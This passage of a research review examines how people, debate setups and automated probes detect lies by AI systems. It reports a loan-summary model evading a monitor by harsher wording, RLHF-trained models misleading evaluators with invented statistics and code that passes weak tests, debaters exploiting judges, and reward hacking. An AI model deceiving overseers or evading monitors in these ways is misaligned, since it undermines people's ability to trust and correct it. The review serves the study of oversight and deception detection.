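Bond and DePaulo could calculate the percentage of correct judgments because experimenters knew which statements were lies. Whether an AI system has lied is often in dispute. A false answer may be an honest error, so Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered correctly when asked in the ordinary way. Park, Goldstein and colleagues instead ask whether a system regularly produces false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

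Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They see three obstacles to identifying it.

A misleading act may be only a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized explicit mentions of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which evaded the monitor. It may have been concealing its bias deliberately, or it may only have learned to use harsher wording.

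Researchers often get models to lie by placing them in a fictional scenario, and a model that plays a deceptive character may just be following instructions. Human experiments have a milder version of this problem, because experimenters usually tell senders to lie. But Bond and DePaulo excluded senders who were playing an imaginary person, and the same rule would exclude many tests of AI lying.

A prompt can change what a model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be answering honestly from different premises.

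Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to test whether a model misleads people strategically. If it does so only when it has reason to think they will believe it, the behavior is less likely to be a reflex. This helps, but it requires knowing what the model believes in each version, which is also hard to establish. Until researchers agree on which statements are lies, an overseer's score for detecting them will depend partly on the definition used. The problem is smaller when the overseer only needs to know whether a claim is true or an action is safe.

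### Rare lies

Even with perfect labels, an overseer would face the problem of base rates. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 statements, of which 10 are lies, and an overseer judges them at the 2006 rates, accepting about 61% of truths and catching about 48% of lies. The overseer will catch about 5 of the lies and wrongly flag about 383 of the 990 truths, so only about 1% of the flagged statements will be lies.

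About 1.2% of the statements judged to be lies would actually be lies, compared with 1% of all the statements, so a second reviewer who checked only those statements would find barely more lies than one who picked the same number at random.

Being less suspicious does not solve the problem. An overseer with the same ability (a d′ of 0.24) who mistook only 1% of truths for lies would make about 10 false accusations and probably catch none of the 10 lies. To catch 5 of the lies and be right in half of all accusations, the overseer could mistake only about 5 truths for lies, which would take far greater ability to tell the two apart.

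### Majority votes

Irving and Askell ask whether teams might succeed where individuals fail, and cite Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each judge is more likely than not to be right and the judges err independently. For example, if 101 independent judges each have a 54% chance of being right about any statement, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. With 1,001 judges, the majority will be right about 99% of the time.

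But 54% is an average across truths and lies, and judges are right about fewer than half of the lies. As Irving and Askell note, voting also makes judgments worse when each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At the 2006 rates, a majority of 101 independent judges would accept about 99% of truths but catch only about 31% of lies. Lowering the threshold for an accusation to 44 votes would correct for the judges' bias toward believing statements, and the group would be right about 82% of the time on both truths and lies.

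Independence is the harder condition to meet. Judges who read the same statement see the same misleading details, and their verdicts depend heavily on how honest the sender seems. If a lie convinces 60% of individual judges, it will convince a majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

If Levine is right that a few transparent liars account for the 54% average, majority voting would leave accuracy at 54%, however many judges voted. Each judge would already spot those few liars, and the majority could only guess about everyone else.

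An AI system could make this worse, because a single model may produce every statement the judges see, and its training may have favoured statements that most people believe. Overseers would gain more from dividing the work than from voting on the same text. For example, one person could check a source while another compares the claim with the system's logs.

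## Experiments in which people judged lying AI systems

The experiment with AI senders that most closely resembles those in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis is *RogueAI*, a detective game that Candussio and colleagues ran for three days at an Italian science festival. Each player read a short case file about a crime and questioned two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One agent was told to always tell the truth. The other had committed the crime in the story and was allowed to lie. The player could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to choose which one to shut down.

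Players picked the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. Random guessing would produce a result this good less than once in 200 times, so the players had some ability to spot the deceptive agent, but not much. They did best in a case about an offensive email (59.9%) and worst in one where a villain was posing as a superhero (46.7%), although the differences among the three cases could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

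Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In about 65% of games, players asked both agents much the same questions, which made no significant difference. Players did slightly worse in games where they asked about specific facts of the case (52.8% against 59.5% in other games), possibly because both agents knew those facts equally well.

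Players made at least one direct accusation in 37% of games. They were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gave the guilty agent a chance to deny it convincingly. However, the difference falls just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison (p of about 0.06), and players who were already struggling may have been more likely to accuse.

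The agents' answers contained useful cues. The deceptive agent hedged, with words such as "perhaps" or "probably", in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one. It asked the player a question back three times as often, and its answers were slightly shorter (71 words against 75). A simple statistical classifier that combined these features with the use of ellipses picked the deceiver in 75.6% of games. Even choosing the agent that used fewer words identified the deceiver 60.8% of the time.

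People are bad at detecting human lies mainly because the cues are weak, but these players seem to have missed fairly strong cues. The cues may have been strong partly because the deceptive agent was instructed to divert the conversation when the player asked about certain details of the crime. Its hedging and counter-questions may therefore reflect that instruction more than lying itself. The classifier was also trained on games labelled with the right answer. The players had no such examples, and neither would an overseer facing a new kind of lie.

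The players were untrained festival visitors, and the game had only three stories. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model might leave fewer cues. The players also had no logs or other evidence to check an answer against.

### Choosing between two senders

The players' accuracy of 56.6% was slightly higher than the 54% for human lies, but their task was easier. Most of Bond and DePaulo's judges assessed one statement at a time. *RogueAI* players knew that exactly one of the two agents was deceptive, so they could compare the agents, and truth bias could not lead them to judge both honest.

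Signal detection theory shows how much this helps. The calculation that follows is a new one and does not come from Candussio and colleagues. For a single statement, as before, the best threshold is half of d′ from the centre of each curve. A judge of two senders needs no threshold and compares one impression with the other. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, but because both of them vary, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The chances of being right are therefore:

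one sender: Φ(d′ / 2)

two senders: Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For the 2006 average d′ of 0.24, the formulas give 54.8% for one sender and 56.7% for two.

The players' score almost exactly matches the second figure, but partly by luck. With 415 games, the 95% confidence interval around 56.6% runs from roughly 52% to 61%, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.07 and 0.41. The 2006 figure is also for judgments of one brief statement, whereas players could hear up to four answers from each agent. The result is consistent with people detecting AI lies about as poorly as human ones, but also with their being noticeably better or worse at it.

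The classifier's 75.6% accuracy converts in the same way to a d′ of about 1.0, so it would be right only about 69% of the time if it judged one agent alone.

### Debates with and without evidence

Judges did far better in an earlier experiment that gave them a way to check some of what the AIs said. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. The judges were told to trust only the marked quotations.

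People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. After a debate, judges scored 88%, close to the 89% that people with access to the text scored on similar questions in earlier research. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, scored 78%.

These judges did not need to sense which debater was sincere. A debater defending the wrong answer could choose its quotations selectively but could not pass off an invented one as genuine, and its opponent could reply with better quotations. When judges got a question wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a debater could have made up a story in which its answer was correct,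 and the judge would have had no way to find out.

Later experiments found that debate still helped, but judges' accuracy stayed well below 88%. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning two GPT-4o debaters, which cited reference sources. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

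In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known technology that had no source text. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

| Claims or questions | Evidence in the debate | Without or before debate | After debate | After a single adviser |
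|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories (2024) | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 (2025) | Cited reference sources | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% (from 61.4%) |
| Little-known technology (2026) | No source text | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% (from 51.3%) |

The 2026 gain is statistically significant, but the judges began below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have produced about half of it. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group that small, a score of 57.6% is not reliably better than chance.

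Together, the three experiments suggest that checkable evidence matters a great deal, although they also differ in their questions, models and judges. Earlier work fits this pattern. In their review of the field, Carro and colleagues note that debate has helped judges when the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, but that without this advantage, judges do not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

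Evidence also affects how much an overseer can rely on a judge's confidence. Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In the 2026 experiments, only 28% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right.

When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy. Debate also did not reliably help the AI models that Carro and colleagues tried as judges. However, Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy, better than the people themselves.

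### One adviser, arguing for a falsehood

The single-adviser sessions are closer to everyday chatbot use than debates are, and averaging their results hides how much the adviser swayed judges. Combining the counts that Rahman and colleagues report for each side shows that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued the true side and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued the false side.

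After hearing the adviser, judges accepted 63% of the false positions, compared with the 52% of lies that Bond and DePaulo's judges accepted. The adviser made judges more willing to agree but barely improved their ability to tell true positions from false ones. Because they already knew something about COVID-19, their d′ was about 0.58 before the advice, and it rose to about 0.67 afterwards.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on oversight, describes two studies in which people judged answers using the output of an AI system that was usually but not always right. It concludes that it is hard to give such judges meaningful assistance.

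When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several possible arguments, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. If people respond the same way, rewarding a model for persuading them is more dangerous when nobody argues the other side.

### Models trained on human approval

Training AI systems on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could select the falsehoods that people find most believable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, the ratings usually come from a program that imitates people's ratings. Wen's team used such programs to train two small models, then asked people to evaluate answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

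For reading questions, 35 evaluators had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of the wrong answers:

- On reading questions, approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward program and from 47% to 70% with another.
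- On programming problems, it rose from 30% to 48%.

After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and quotations. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few simple ones that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on these answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the change. They were able to check the answers but had too little time to do so fully.

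Later work has considerably weakened this apparently direct evidence that approval training makes falsehoods harder to catch. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. That mechanism remains plausible, but Wen's figures are a poor guide to how strong it is in ordinary training.

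Newer experiments have trained debaters using AI judges. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, one experiment in 2026 raised accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. Neither result shows how well people would judge such debates.

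### Automated detectors of AI lies

An overseer could instead have a program judge whether an AI is lying. Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used for detectors of human lies. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so it is comparable to accuracy in a two-way choice like the one in *RogueAI*. The players' 56.6% is therefore roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.57, although the detectors faced different lies.

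Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 responses from open models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. In some, models denied abilities they had. In others, they agreed with a user's mistake or contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere. The researchers trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to recognize lies. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training whether the transcript contained a lie.

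The detectors had apparently learned what each setting looked like. One trained on a false claim of inability could spot another such claim in a chess problem, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training. These scores depend on uncertain labels, because a review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original judgments of what counted as a lie.

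Other detectors, called probes, use a model's internal activity instead of its words. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions.

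When von Klinski's team placed true and false answers after the same instructions, several probes failed. One fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually scored the true answer as more deceptive than the false one. The team then tested whether the probes were detecting obedience rather than honesty. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Almost every earlier probe ranked most such pairs the wrong way round. A probe based on Cundy and Gleave's work on training with lie detectors had scored 0.90 on role-play but scored 0.03 on this test.

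von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training examples included correct answers that broke instructions. It scored 0.98 on the role-play test with shared instructions and stayed above 0.90 on all three models they tried. They had designed it to avoid the particular confusions they tested, however, and they expect that others remain.

In a July 2026 contest to detect lying by AI models, the best entries reached AUROCs of about 0.95 from the conversation alone and 0.97 with access to the model's internal activity, according to EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month. These scores may overstate how well the detectors work, because teams could submit repeatedly against the same two datasets. The organizers' own text-based detector scored about 0.96 on one dataset but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other, so it may have been detecting something specific to the first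 dataset.

EleutherAI's main method was closer to fact-checking than to judging whether a speaker seems honest. A small trusted model answered the question, broke the suspect's reply into separate claims and looked for false ones. In a later test, EleutherAI gave AI judges 120 conversations in which the suspect always used the same words to say it did not know the answer. The judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what a similar model would know.

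Like an overseer's own fact-checking, that approach works less well when the suspect knows much more than the judge, and it misses omissions. EleutherAI expects that omissions and slanted reports may matter more as people trust models with more important decisions, but the contest did not test for them.
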